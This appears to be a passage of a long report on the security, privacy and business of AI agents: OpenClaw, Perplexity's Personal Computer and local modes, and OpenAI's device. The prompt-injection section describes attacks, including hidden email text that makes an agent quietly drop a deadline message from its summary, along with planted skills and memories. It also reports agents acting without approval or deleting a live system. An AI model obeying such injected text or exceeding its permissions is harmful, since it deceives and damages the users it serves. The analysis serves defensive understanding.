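AppleInsider also reported that sensitive actions in a task started from an iPhone required two-factor authentication. This would not help if the agent misunderstood the task and the real user confirmed the action.

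### Six advisories a day

Security researchers found many flaws in OpenClaw. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 advisories, or formal notices of a security flaw, filed between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day. In the second half of February, 150 arrived while the developers were still merging fixes for the first 73.

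The Gateway, which connects everything else, accounted for 121 advisories, 54 of them high or critical. Another 119 concerned the chat channels, where OpenClaw often recognised its owner by details that a sender could change on the chat platform, so a stranger might pass as the owner. Sandboxing was also weak, because its strength depended on how each owner had configured the container software.

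A flaw in early versions of OpenClaw let a malicious web page take control of a visitor's agent, even if the Gateway accepted only local connections. The developers fixed it on 29 January, less than 24 hours after it was reported, according to the security company Admin By Request. The flaw became public on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The developers fixed a related flaw just as quickly on 26 February.

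That is a good response, but a fix protects only the people who install it, and OpenClaw's frequent and sometimes disruptive updates made installing fixes harder. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws.

Perplexity can repair its servers for every customer at once, which is an advantage. Most of the 470 advisories concerned ordinary software faults, such as weak login checks, many of which a competent company can prevent or repair. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads.

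The number of advisories can't show that Personal Computer had fewer flaws than OpenClaw. Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code, and its fame attracted researchers. Perplexity's code is private, so outsiders are less likely to find its flaws.

### Malicious skills and planted memories

OpenClaw's skills were a risk even without a software fault. Anyone with a GitHub account could upload a skill to ClawHub, and an agent could add skills to itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) points out. OpenClaw treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that worked entirely through the text given to the model, so OpenClaw's checks on commands didn't apply.

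ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* reports that researchers found malware on GitHub disguised as the OpenClaw installer. The warning recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and turning off automatic updates for add-ons, since an attacker could tamper with an update.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested a live OpenClaw installation in 12 scenarios with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks that planted harmful material in the agent's skills, memory or identity files succeeded at high rates with every model. The paper concludes that the weakness lies in the architecture. *ClawSafety* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead OpenClaw agents. They documented eleven failures and found that the agents could not reliably tell their owners from other people.

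These results matter for Personal Computer because it also gives a model access to private files, messages and tools that can act on them. Perplexity could restrict that access more carefully, but Personal Computer could not work without it.

### Warnings from China

Chinese authorities issued several warnings about OpenClaw in the week that Perplexity announced Personal Computer. On 10 March the country's computer emergency response team warned that attackers could take full control of OpenClaw because of its broad permissions and weak default settings. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reports that the team cited existing cases of prompt injection, malicious plug-ins and operational errors. Several local governments were offering money for OpenClaw projects at the time.

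Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this. Some organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The ban extended to personal phones for some staff, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns*.

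On 11 March the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a list of "six dos and six don'ts", which included using official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent as few privileges as possible (Caixin, *Tech Brief (March 12)*, 2026). The Ministry of State Security followed with a safety manual on 17 March (summarised in MLex, *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*, 2026).

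A managed product can have safer defaults and better maintenance. But the manual's objections also covered high system privileges and autonomous execution, and Perplexity was selling a product with both.

Western experts were also cautious. Goldman (2026) reported in February that the researcher Shea-Blymyer thought average users might want to avoid OpenClaw unless they wanted to be the subject of security research.

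### Safer ways to run OpenClaw

Companies soon offered ways to reduce these risks. In mid-March, Nvidia introduced NemoClaw, a set of services that it said would make OpenClaw more reliable and secure. The Information reported that if an agent on one of Genspark's rented virtual computers downloaded malware, the customer could reset or destroy that computer.

The United Nations University built its own sandboxed version for organisations. One agent browses the web while a second keeps injected instructions away from API keys and private workspace data. Administrators can suspend a user from a central dashboard.

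So Perplexity's claim depends on which version of OpenClaw a customer has in mind. Being safer than an outdated copy exposed to the internet is much easier than being safer than one of these versions.

### How often hidden text misleads an agent

Prompt injection affects all three products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is particularly hard to defend against because the malicious instructions arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

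The largest measurement comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants got an ordinary task that an agent was already carrying out, and one place to hide text, such as an email or part of a web page. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its answer to the user.

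In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Hidden instructions in a marketing email cause the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. Every model failed at least sometimes:

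| Measurement | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model | 8.5% |
| Agents using tools such as email, all models | 4.82% |
| Agents operating a screen, all models | 3.13% |
| Coding agents, all models | 2.51% |

For computer use alone, the figures were 1.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

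Dziemian and colleagues call these results an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The results therefore don't show how likely a real agent is to fall for a real email. Most models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Some of the researchers worked for companies whose models were in the test, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

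Even a low attack success rate matters for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day. If each of 100 hostile emails had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 39 per cent.

*INFUSE*, a more recent benchmark published in October 2026, reported higher figures. On average, attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs according to an AI judge and 15.4 per cent according to an automatic check. GPT-5 failed 26.3 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 12.6 per cent and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano 8.4 per cent, so a more capable model was not always safer. The benchmark's tests differ too much from the competition's to show that the problem had grown.

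Perplexity's mixture of models complicates its safety claim, because an agent that sends work to many models may be only as resistant to attack as the one that reads a malicious page. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At launch, Perplexity used Claude to direct its cloud agent but a Gemini model for deep research, which involves reading many pages written by strangers. Perplexity may have reduced the risk by using a newer Gemini model or adding its own filters.

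### Weaknesses in the managed products

In early March, researchers at Zenity Labs disclosed a vulnerability in Perplexity's own Comet browser. Intelligibberish's *Perplexity's Personal Computer Wants 24/7 Access to Your Files* (2026) mentioned it three days after the Personal Computer announcement and asked whether the promised safeguards were enough.

Anthropic was more open about the limits of its product. When it added computer use to Cowork, it advised people to start with apps they trusted and not to work with sensitive data. It also warned that threats were "constantly evolving". Avoiding sensitive data is hard with an office agent, since most office work involves something confidential.

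Gael Breton, whom Axios had quoted praising Dispatch, also called it "90% more secure" than OpenClaw. Breton had not measured anything and was using the number as a figure of speech.

Professional engineers have accidents with agents too. Axios reported in March that an in-house agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice and accidentally gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information, though Meta had no evidence that anyone used it. At Amazon Web Services, someone set an agent's permissions wrongly, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

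### Approving without reading

Perplexity's claim rested mainly on approval, and approval works only if people read the requests. There is good evidence that many don't.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, it might show a script's name but not what the script would do to the user's files. The paper covered only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prevents damage.

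*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who repeatedly approves the same request may be tired or in a hurry rather than more trusting. An agent that learns from past approvals could therefore mistake fatigue for permission.

Reading approval requests carefully doesn't always help either. Suppose the agent asks to email a spreadsheet to an accountant. The request looks fine, but a hidden instruction may have changed the address or added a client list to the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the information a user needs may not be in the action they are approving. It also cites research showing that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

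Commercial agents have not solved this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five of them and found that they relied heavily on users to approve actions. Often the only alternative was an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over, as in Anthropic's automatic mode.

Permissions based on an action's consequences might be easier to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such rules with people who had no software background. The rules covered spending money, sending messages, deleting things and opening private information. Perplexity could reasonably publish those four categories as its definition of "sensitive."

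### A company's cloud or a badly configured Mac

Perplexity's controls don't address the loss of privacy from using its servers. Cult of Mac warned in March that the assumptions behind the phrase "secure servers" were worth examining. A server can be secure against outsiders and still hold data that the customer would rather not share with Perplexity.

Fastio's *How to Configure Perplexity Personal Computer Privacy and Data Controls* lists account settings for data retention, incognito mode and opting out of AI training. Since September, Hybrid Compute has also let a small model on the Mac handle some private steps.

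A bookkeeper might keep 50 clients' tax returns on a Mac. In the April release of Personal Computer, anything the agent read in those returns could pass through Perplexity and a model provider. OpenClaw with a cloud model would still send the text to the provider, but not to Perplexity. With a local model, the returns could stay in the office.

But if the bookkeeper had left OpenClaw outdated and open to the internet, a stranger might read all the returns and use the email account to write to the clients. For someone who doesn't know how to check this, the badly configured Mac is the greater danger. A careful administrator with a local model and a separate machine could reasonably conclude that OpenClaw is safer. The bookkeeper would also need to know whether the clients had agreed to let a cloud company process their returns.

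### How far the evidence supports Perplexity

The claim is plausible for the customers Perplexity wanted most, people with little technical knowledge who would otherwise have installed OpenClaw themselves. They would get central maintenance and a kill switch without configuring anything. If approval worked as described, it could also prevent an accident like Yue's.

There is much less reason to believe Personal Computer resisted prompt injection better than OpenClaw. It used models from the same companies, read the same kinds of emails and web pages, and relied on approvals that people often give without reading. It was also not clearly safer than OpenClaw running in a well-run sandbox, and it was less private than OpenClaw running with a local model.

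The attack tests described here covered OpenClaw, similar agents or the underlying models, but not Personal Computer. Perplexity also made its claim five weeks before the product went on sale, so the reporters who repeated it in March could not have checked it. Gadget Hacks noted that nobody had independently verified even Perplexity's examples of what the agent could do.

A fair test would give both agents the same model, a copy of the same inbox and the same hostile emails. It would run OpenClaw twice, once as a beginner would set it up and once in a sandbox with approvals on. It should also have ordinary users answer the approval requests, because a security researcher would read them much more carefully than most customers do.

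## Perplexity's route into hardware through other companies' machines

On 25 November 2024, fifteen months before Perplexity launched its agent, Srinivas wrote on X that he was considering making an under-$50 device that would "reliably answer your questions voice to voice", as Mathew (2024) reported in *Perplexity to develop voice-to-voice AI gadget for answering search queries*. He would go ahead if the post got more than 5,000 likes, according to Business Today's *Perplexity AI teases $50 voice-enabled AI device, sparks mixed reactions* (2024). The post got 8,000, but MediaPost's *Perplexity Eyeing AI Device That Will Answer Questions* also noted replies from people who said they already had smartphones.

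Perplexity had not released the gadget by December 2026, and there is no public sign that the idea went beyond the post. The smartphone objection was reasonable, since people can install Perplexity's app on a phone for free. A $50 price would also have to cover parts, manufacturing and shipping, and Perplexity would keep paying to generate answers for as long as the owner used the device.

Perplexity instead put its software on machines that other companies had already designed and sold.

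### Phones, and an offer for Chrome

Motorola agreed in 2025 to preinstall Perplexity on its phones. TBPN Digest's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas on the AI voice assistant race* (2025), a summary of an interview from that April, describes Perplexity as the phones' "default Android assistant" and credits the deal with breaking Google's financial hold on phone makers. That description deserves some caution because it comes from one side of the deal. Preinstalling an app doesn't necessarily make it the assistant that opens when the phone's owner presses the assistant button.

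Samsung brought Perplexity to the Galaxy S26, its flagship phone, in 2026. The financial terms of the two agreements are not public, including whether Perplexity paid for its place, shared revenue or got it free.

The interview helps explain why Perplexity wanted these deals. Srinivas expected differences in quality between AI models to disappear within weeks, so a company would have to win by completing tasks for people on the devices and in the browsers they already used. By 2026 Perplexity's executives were arguing instead that models were becoming more specialised, but the company was just as keen to get onto people's devices. In August 2025 it had even made an unsolicited $34.5 billion cash offer for Google's Chrome browser, far more than Perplexity itself was worth, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Perplexity Finalizes $20 Billion Valuation Round*, but Google kept Chrome.

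A deal to put an assistant on phones brings it users, but the phone's operating system still limits what it can do inside other apps. The spring release of Personal Computer gave Perplexity much deeper access on the Mac, though the models still ran in the cloud. Between August and October 2026, the company moved the models onto customers' machines.

### Portable Computer, which starts on the user's machine

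Before Perplexity had an agent, Srinivas argued in a podcast interview that the rush to build huge data centres could prove misplaced if AI models moved onto people's own devices (Mukesh, 2026, *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*). Seven weeks later, Perplexity launched an agent that ran entirely in data centres.

In June, Perplexity announced that Computer would start splitting tasks between a local model and cloud models in July, on Intel and Nvidia chips, according to Fla in *Perplexity Computer adds hybrid agentic inference for local and cloud AI*. But the first product to arrive, Portable Computer, launched on 25 August and does everything on the user's machine unless the user agrees otherwise.

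People could already run open models at home, but they had to download the model, set up an inference engine (the program that runs it), and connect a harness, tools and a sandbox. In *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, Nuñez (2026) explains that Perplexity packaged all of these in one app with the same interface as its cloud agent.

The harness needed more work than the interface. A harness built for a frontier model can fill the prompt with long instructions and dozens of tool descriptions, and the model will usually cope. A small model gets lost. Qwen 3.8 27B, the open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Portable Computer uses, can accept about 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that it begins to struggle beyond 100,000. The company therefore made several changes:

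- It shortened the standing instructions and kept only a small set of core tools.
- It turned other abilities into skills that the harness loads when a task needs them and removes afterwards.
- It replaced wordy connectors for services such as Gmail and GitHub with compact command-line tools.
- It added automatic checks on whether a task is still going well.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* that when a prompt still grows too long, the harness summarises it to get back under 100,000 tokens. The same kind of summarising lost Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

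The sandbox is stricter than many open-source harnesses, which run commands with all of the user's permissions. If the sandbox isn't working, Portable Computer doesn't run tools. It also blocks network connections that the user hasn't authorised. Tom's Guide still wanted more detail about what the agent could reach from inside the sandbox.

In Perplexity's demonstration, the agent read a folder of an investor's tax forms and flagged unnecessary fees while the credit counter stayed at zero. Harder tasks involve the cloud. For example, an employment lawyer might have a 20-page statement from a nurse who lost a job after reporting a medication error, and want a brief that compares the nurse's case with earlier ones.

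With Portable Computer, the local model plans the job, reads the statement and lists the relevant facts, none of which has to leave the office. Finding earlier cases requires a web search, so at least the search terms do leave. If the legal argument is too hard for the local model, the agent asks the lawyer for permission to send that one step to a frontier model. This reveals little if the step is a general question about dismissing whistleblowers, but a lot if it quotes the nurse's account of the night in question. To know which it is, the lawyer has to read the request before approving it, which many users don't do.

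### Hybrid Compute, which starts in the cloud

Hybrid Compute came to the Mac on 1 September and works in the other direction. A frontier model in the cloud plans the task, searches the web and does the hardest reasoning. It hands steps that involve private material to a smaller model on the Mac. Voorhees reported that the user picks the cloud model that directs the work, and Perplexity chooses the cloud models that assist it.

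Perplexity's Privacy Gate is a classifier, a small model on the Mac that only detects sensitive text. According to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026), it checks prompts, tool results, the agent's memory and its logs before they reach the cloud. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* explains that when the gate finds sensitive text, it can keep the step on the Mac, mask the details, refuse the action or ask the user. It handles passwords, card numbers and government identity numbers most strictly.

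In the lawyer's case, the job would go roughly like this:

1. The lawyer asks for the brief, perhaps from an iPhone. The Mac in the office has to be switched on with the Perplexity app running.
2. The cloud model makes a plan and starts looking for earlier cases.
3. The classifier flags the nurse's statement. The lawyer checks the list of files the app wants to keep on the Mac, and can add any it missed.
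4. The local model reads the statement and turns it into anonymous research questions.
5. The cloud model answers them from public case law, and the app returns one finished result.

Step 4 is clever, but removing a name doesn't always make a person anonymous. "Can a hospital dismiss a nurse for reporting an error?" could be about thousands of people. If the local model adds the ward, the drug and the month, a colleague could identify the nurse immediately.

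The classifier also misses a larger share of sensitive details in long documents. Gear Live (2026) notes that, by Perplexity's own figures, the share it finds (its recall) falls from about 0.97 on short passages to about 0.69 on documents of more than 10,000 characters. A 20-page statement might have 50,000 characters. If it contained 100 sensitive details, the classifier would miss about 31 of them, compared with about 3 at the short-passage rate.

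If the lawyer chooses masking, the 31 missed details go to the cloud, but the misses do no harm if the lawyer sees a few flags and decides to keep the whole file on the Mac.

The classifier also isn't really designed to find one kind of confidential text. Perplexity has published a detector with about 600 million parameters, and its description, *pplx-pii-masking*, lists nine categories: names, account numbers, web addresses, dates, postal addresses, emails, phone numbers, other personal details and secrets. "We would settle for half" may be the most damaging sentence in the lawyer's notes, but it fits none of these categories.

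The published model also scores how sensitive a whole conversation is, which could in principle catch such a sentence. But technical notes on a converted version of *pplx-pii-masking* describe this score as "weakly discriminative". Text full of personal details scored only about 0.02 to 0.12 out of 1, and the notes advise developers to calibrate the score before relying on it. Perplexity may have done this in its own app. Even so, a lawyer would be wise to choose the confidential files by hand and use the classifier as a second check.

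### The Mac gets a fully local mode

Perplexity launched Portable Computer in August without announcing a macOS version. It added one on 20 October as a local-first mode in its existing Mac app. The model and the agent both run on the Mac, and Hall reported that they can work with files, Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers. Users can choose Qwen 3.6 or a version of it that Perplexity has trained further for its own harness.

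The lawyer could now summarise the nurse's statement on a train without a connection. The agent would need permission before going online to compare the statement with case law. The result would probably be weaker than with Hybrid Compute, because a small model would be planning the brief. But a detector's mistake could no longer send part of the statement to the cloud, because everything stays on the Mac by default.

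| | Portable Computer | Hybrid Compute | Local-first Mac mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch in 2026 | 25 August | 1 September | 20 October |
| Where a task starts | Nvidia hardware | The cloud | The Mac |
| What plans the task | A local 27-billion-parameter model | A frontier model | A local version of Qwen 3.6 |
| How private text can reach the cloud | The user approves it | The user allows it or the classifier misses it | The user approves it |
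| Memory | At least 24GB on the graphics card | 24GB, with 32GB recommended | 36GB recommended |

Pro subscribers can use all three, and work a local model does uses no credits on any of them. That removes the main obstacle to running an always-on agent on the $20 plan, at least for jobs a small model can handle.

### What Perplexity's tests measured

The most prominent test results Perplexity published with Portable Computer come from its Local Knowledge Work Bench, a set of 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. According to TechSpot, the agent scored 82.6 per cent with Qwen 3.8 27B and 85.4 per cent with PPLX 27B, Perplexity's further-trained version of the same model.

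| Agent | Knowledge work | BrowseComp | ParseBench-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portable Computer with Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.6% | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| Pi | 77.6% | 50.2% | 13.9% |
| Hermes | 74.0% | 43.9% | 34.6% |

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, and ParseBench tests how well it extracts information from documents. Pi and Hermes are rival harnesses, so the table is better evidence about harnesses than about models. It supports Perplexity's argument that a small model works better in a harness designed for it.

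The knowledge-work scores are the weakest part of this evidence. Perplexity wrote the tasks, built the winning harness and ran the test. The margin over Pi is 5 points, and the extra training added only 2.8, or about one and a half tasks out of 53. The trained model also used 678,000 tokens against ordinary Qwen's 520,000, so some of its advantage may come from working for longer. None of the percentages matches a whole number of tasks, so Perplexity must have given partial credit or averaged several runs, and an 82.6 per cent score doesn't mean that 82.6 per cent of the documents were ready to send.

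These results can't show how far local models are behind frontier ones, because the comparison doesn't include a frontier model. Perplexity's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 do. This benchmark gives an agent technical jobs to complete by typing commands:

| Who did the work | Tasks completed | Estimated cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B alone | 59.6% | No cloud charge |
| Qwen, with Claude Opus 5 as an adviser | 73.0% | $0.415 |
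| Claude Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 |

The local model, Qwen, failed four in ten tasks, while the frontier model, Opus, failed fewer than two in ten. Letting Qwen consult Opus on the difficult parts closed 59 per cent of the gap between them and cost 36 per cent less than using Opus throughout.

I'm not sure the mixed arrangement is a bargain. Over 100 tasks, it costs $41.50 and completes 73, while Opus alone costs $65 and completes about 82. The extra tasks cost about $2.50 each, and most professionals would pay that to avoid finishing a failed job by hand. Consulting Opus also sends part of the work to the cloud, which gives up some privacy. The mixed arrangement is best for material that is mostly confidential but has a few hard steps that aren't.

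In May, Hazy Research, a Stanford group that develops software for local AI, concluded in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) that local models could handle most requests people send to personal agents such as OpenClaw. In *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI*, the investor Tunguz compared local models with a cloud version of DeepSeek V4 on 25 tasks, such as researching startups and summarising articles, with another model as the judge. Tunguz put the local Qwen 3.8 27B in the same class as the cloud model, which is roughly 28 times larger, and suggested that small models make up for knowing less by reasoning more.

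Perplexity doesn't claim that Hybrid Compute performs as well as a fully cloud-based system. In *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, Engadget asked Jon Staff, who runs the company's Mac products, whether it had tested one against the other. Staff gave no figures, but said that using only frontier models would "almost always" give a better result, and that some users would care more about privacy or cost.

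The evidence suggests that a model running at home can summarise, sort and extract information. A frontier model is still much safer for long jobs in which each step depends on the last, which are the jobs people most want to hand over.

### What the hardware costs

The memory requirements depend on the size of the models, which engineers often compress so that each parameter takes half a byte. At that size, Qwen 3.8 27B needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves space on a 24-gigabyte graphics card for the text it is working on. The larger model for the Mac, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, needs about 17.5 gigabytes, and macOS and the user's other apps share the same memory. It runs faster than its size suggests because only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for each token, but the Mac still has to hold all 35 billion in memory.

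The basic $599 Mac mini that people bought for OpenClaw in the spring had 16 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what Perplexity recommends for the local-first mode. Someone who bought one for Personal Computer in April could still use the cloud, but would probably need another Mac to use that mode.

The cheapest Nvidia option is an existing gaming computer with a card such as the GeForce RTX 3090. Nuñez reported that Portable Computer supported such cards on Linux from the first day, although NVIDIA said at the time that support was "coming soon". Perplexity optimised Portable Computer for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia listed the 4-terabyte model at $4,699 at launch, and Android Authority's *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (2026) described the drawback as "a $5,000 NVIDIA setup".

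In the Terminal-Bench test, mixing local and cloud models saved 23.5 cents a task compared with using Opus alone. At that rate, a DGX Spark would pay for itself after about 20,000 tasks, or five and a half years at ten a day, without counting electricity. It would pay for itself in fewer tasks if it replaced work bought with Perplexity's credits. A job that uses 500 credits in the cloud costs $5, so 940 such jobs would cover the price of the machine if the local model did them equally well.

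Saving money is a poor reason for most individuals to buy special hardware, though it's a better reason to use what they already own. A law firm or clinic that can't send its files to a cloud company has a stronger reason to buy special hardware, because the alternative to a $4,699 computer may be having no agent.

### Depending on Apple and Nvidia

Using other companies' machines spares Perplexity the cost of factories, unsold stock and repairs. It also gives those companies an incentive to promote Perplexity. A local agent is a good reason to buy a Mac with more memory, and 9to5Mac's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac* noted that Apple featured Perplexity when it launched the M6 Mac mini in August. Perplexity's spokesperson said in September that Apple had also mentioned the company in an earnings call.

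Apple has the stronger position, though. Personal Computer works only because macOS lets one app read files and operate other apps with the user's permission. Apple could restrict those permissions in any update, probably with a good security argument, and Perplexity would have to redesign the product. Avoiding the Mac App Store gives Perplexity some freedom over distribution but no control over macOS. Apple is also a competitor, and by October it was putting its own assistant, Siri AI, into a new Apple TV and HomePod mini. Support for Windows and Linux gives Perplexity some protection, but it is still exposed because it has done most of its work on local apps on the Mac.

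Nvidia had invested in Perplexity by 2025. It worked closely with Perplexity on Portable Computer, makes the only graphics cards that product supports, and is supplying one of its next models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Perplexity's cloud agent also needs a lot of computing power, much of it likely from Nvidia chips.

Perplexity's local models come from Alibaba, which lets anyone download Qwen, and Google, which does the same with Gemma, the smallest option for the Mac. Perplexity could lose access to future versions, but it would keep the ones it has already shipped.

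### The Nvidia talks

In August, just before the Portable Computer launch, The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported that Nvidia was considering an investment in a round worth billions of dollars. Huxiu's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026) reported that Nvidia had first considered paying billions to license some of Perplexity's technology and hiring some of its staff. The talks then turned to an ordinary purchase of shares, which would leave Perplexity's team in place.

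*Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the objection that such a deal is circular, because Nvidia would be funding a company that buys Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees that it is circular. Suppose Nvidia invested $1 billion and Perplexity spent $600 million of it on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia would get most of its cash back, could report $600 million in sales, and would own shares whose value could later rise or fall sharply. The sales would be real, since Perplexity would use the chips, but they would be weaker evidence of demand than $600 million from a customer spending its own money.

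In early December there was still no public sign that the round had closed. In October, Pritchard (2026) found in *Perplexity Valuation 2026* that most of the valuations in circulation traced back to a single 2025 round. The $30 billion figure should therefore count as a price under discussion that nobody is known to have paid.

| Date | Valuation | New money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | $14 billion | $500 million |
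| Summer 2025 | $18 billion | $100 million |
| September 2025 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| August 2026, in talks | More than $30 billion | Billions |

Perplexity sought an $18 billion valuation in May 2025, but investors resisted. Asianet Newsable's *Perplexity reportedly boosts valuation to $18B following fresh funding round* reports that new investors approached the company after that round closed and agreed to the higher price. Less than two months of ordinary business is unlikely to explain the increase, which probably had more to do with investors' appetite for AI companies.

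Perplexity's annualised revenue, which is its recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from under $250 million at the start of 2026 to $500 million in April and above $750 million by August. Huxiu credits the growth to Perplexity Computer, launched in February. There is no equally firm figure for mid-2025, though revenue was presumably lower than in January 2026.

At $30 billion, investors would be paying about 40 times annualised revenue. Huxiu puts the same ratio at 34 for OpenAI and 20.5 for Anthropic. But Perplexity's valuation of $20 billion was at least 80 times its revenue in January, so the company had become cheaper by this measure. Whether 40 is reasonable depends on how much of each dollar Perplexity keeps after paying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their models, which revenue figures don't show.

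Local computing could both help and hurt that share, because when a subscriber's own Mac does the work, Perplexity pays no model bill but also sells no credits. A Pro subscriber who moved every task to the Mac would bring Perplexity $20 a month, however much the agent did.

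## OpenAI's device with Jony Ive, and how the two routes differ

While Perplexity was adapting its agent to Macs and Nvidia computers, OpenAI was designing its own machine. In May 2025 it announced that it was buying io Products, a small startup co-founded by Jony Ive, the iPhone's designer. Fortune (2025) put the price at about $6.5 billion. Seventeen months later OpenAI still had no device on sale, but it told a court that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", as reported in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

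### Who does what

io's staff became OpenAI's hardware group, which had grown to more than 400 people by July 2026. Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, describe a team that works in io's original building, across San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters. Tang Tan, a co-founder of io who had spent more than 24 years at Apple, runs it as chief hardware officer.

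Ive leads the project but isn't an OpenAI employee. He still runs LoveFrom, his own design firm, which has 50 to 60 people in San Francisco and sets the look of the devices. Tan's engineers then have to make something a factory can mass-produce. Forlini and Herrera point out that this arrangement brings a lot of talent together but could lead to clashes between the organisations.

### What OpenAI has confirmed and what has leaked

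Most of what the public knows about the device comes from unnamed sources.

| | OpenAI's own statements | Reports from unnamed sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Not a wearable | A ring-shaped speaker with a camera but no screen |
| Price | Not announced | $300 to $400 |
| Shipping date | Not before the end of February 2027 | 2027 |
| Later products | A "family of devices" | Possibly a lamp, glasses, a pin or a phone |

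OpenAI has already delayed the device. In a commercial released with the purchase announcement, it promised to show the work "next year" (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the device was on schedule, according to heise's *OpenAI: First hardware product "on track"*. Less than a month later, OpenAI told a court that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027 and that it had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) reported.

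A statement to a court is better evidence than a remark at a conference, because misleading a judge can have serious consequences. But a late date also helped OpenAI, which was asking the court to postpone a hearing. February 2027 is the earliest possible date, and OpenAI has not promised to meet it.

The leaks about the design mostly agree, but they aren't all independent. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026) both summarise one Bloomberg report from July. That report described a speaker with a battery, a camera and parts that move by themselves, and said OpenAI wanted the device to feel like a physical version of ChatGPT. The Information had separately reported a speaker with a camera in February, so those details are better supported. A source also told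 Forlini and Herrera that the design of the first device was final.

The reported price has risen from $200–$300 in February (MacRumors, *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera*, 2026) to $300–$400 by August (Washenko, *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400*, 2026).

### The fight over the name "io"

OpenAI can't call the device io. iyO, which makes a voice-controlled headset, sued in June 2025 because the names sound the same. It claimed investors had lost interest because of the confusion. A judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name, and OpenAI removed it from its website. An appeals court upheld the order that December.

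In February 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped the name anyway and asked to postpone the next hearing until January 2027, about a month before the earliest launch date. Judge Trina Thompson called the request a "red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026). On 23 April she extended the ban until the lawsuit ends, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reported. As of 2025, the trial was due to start in January 2028.

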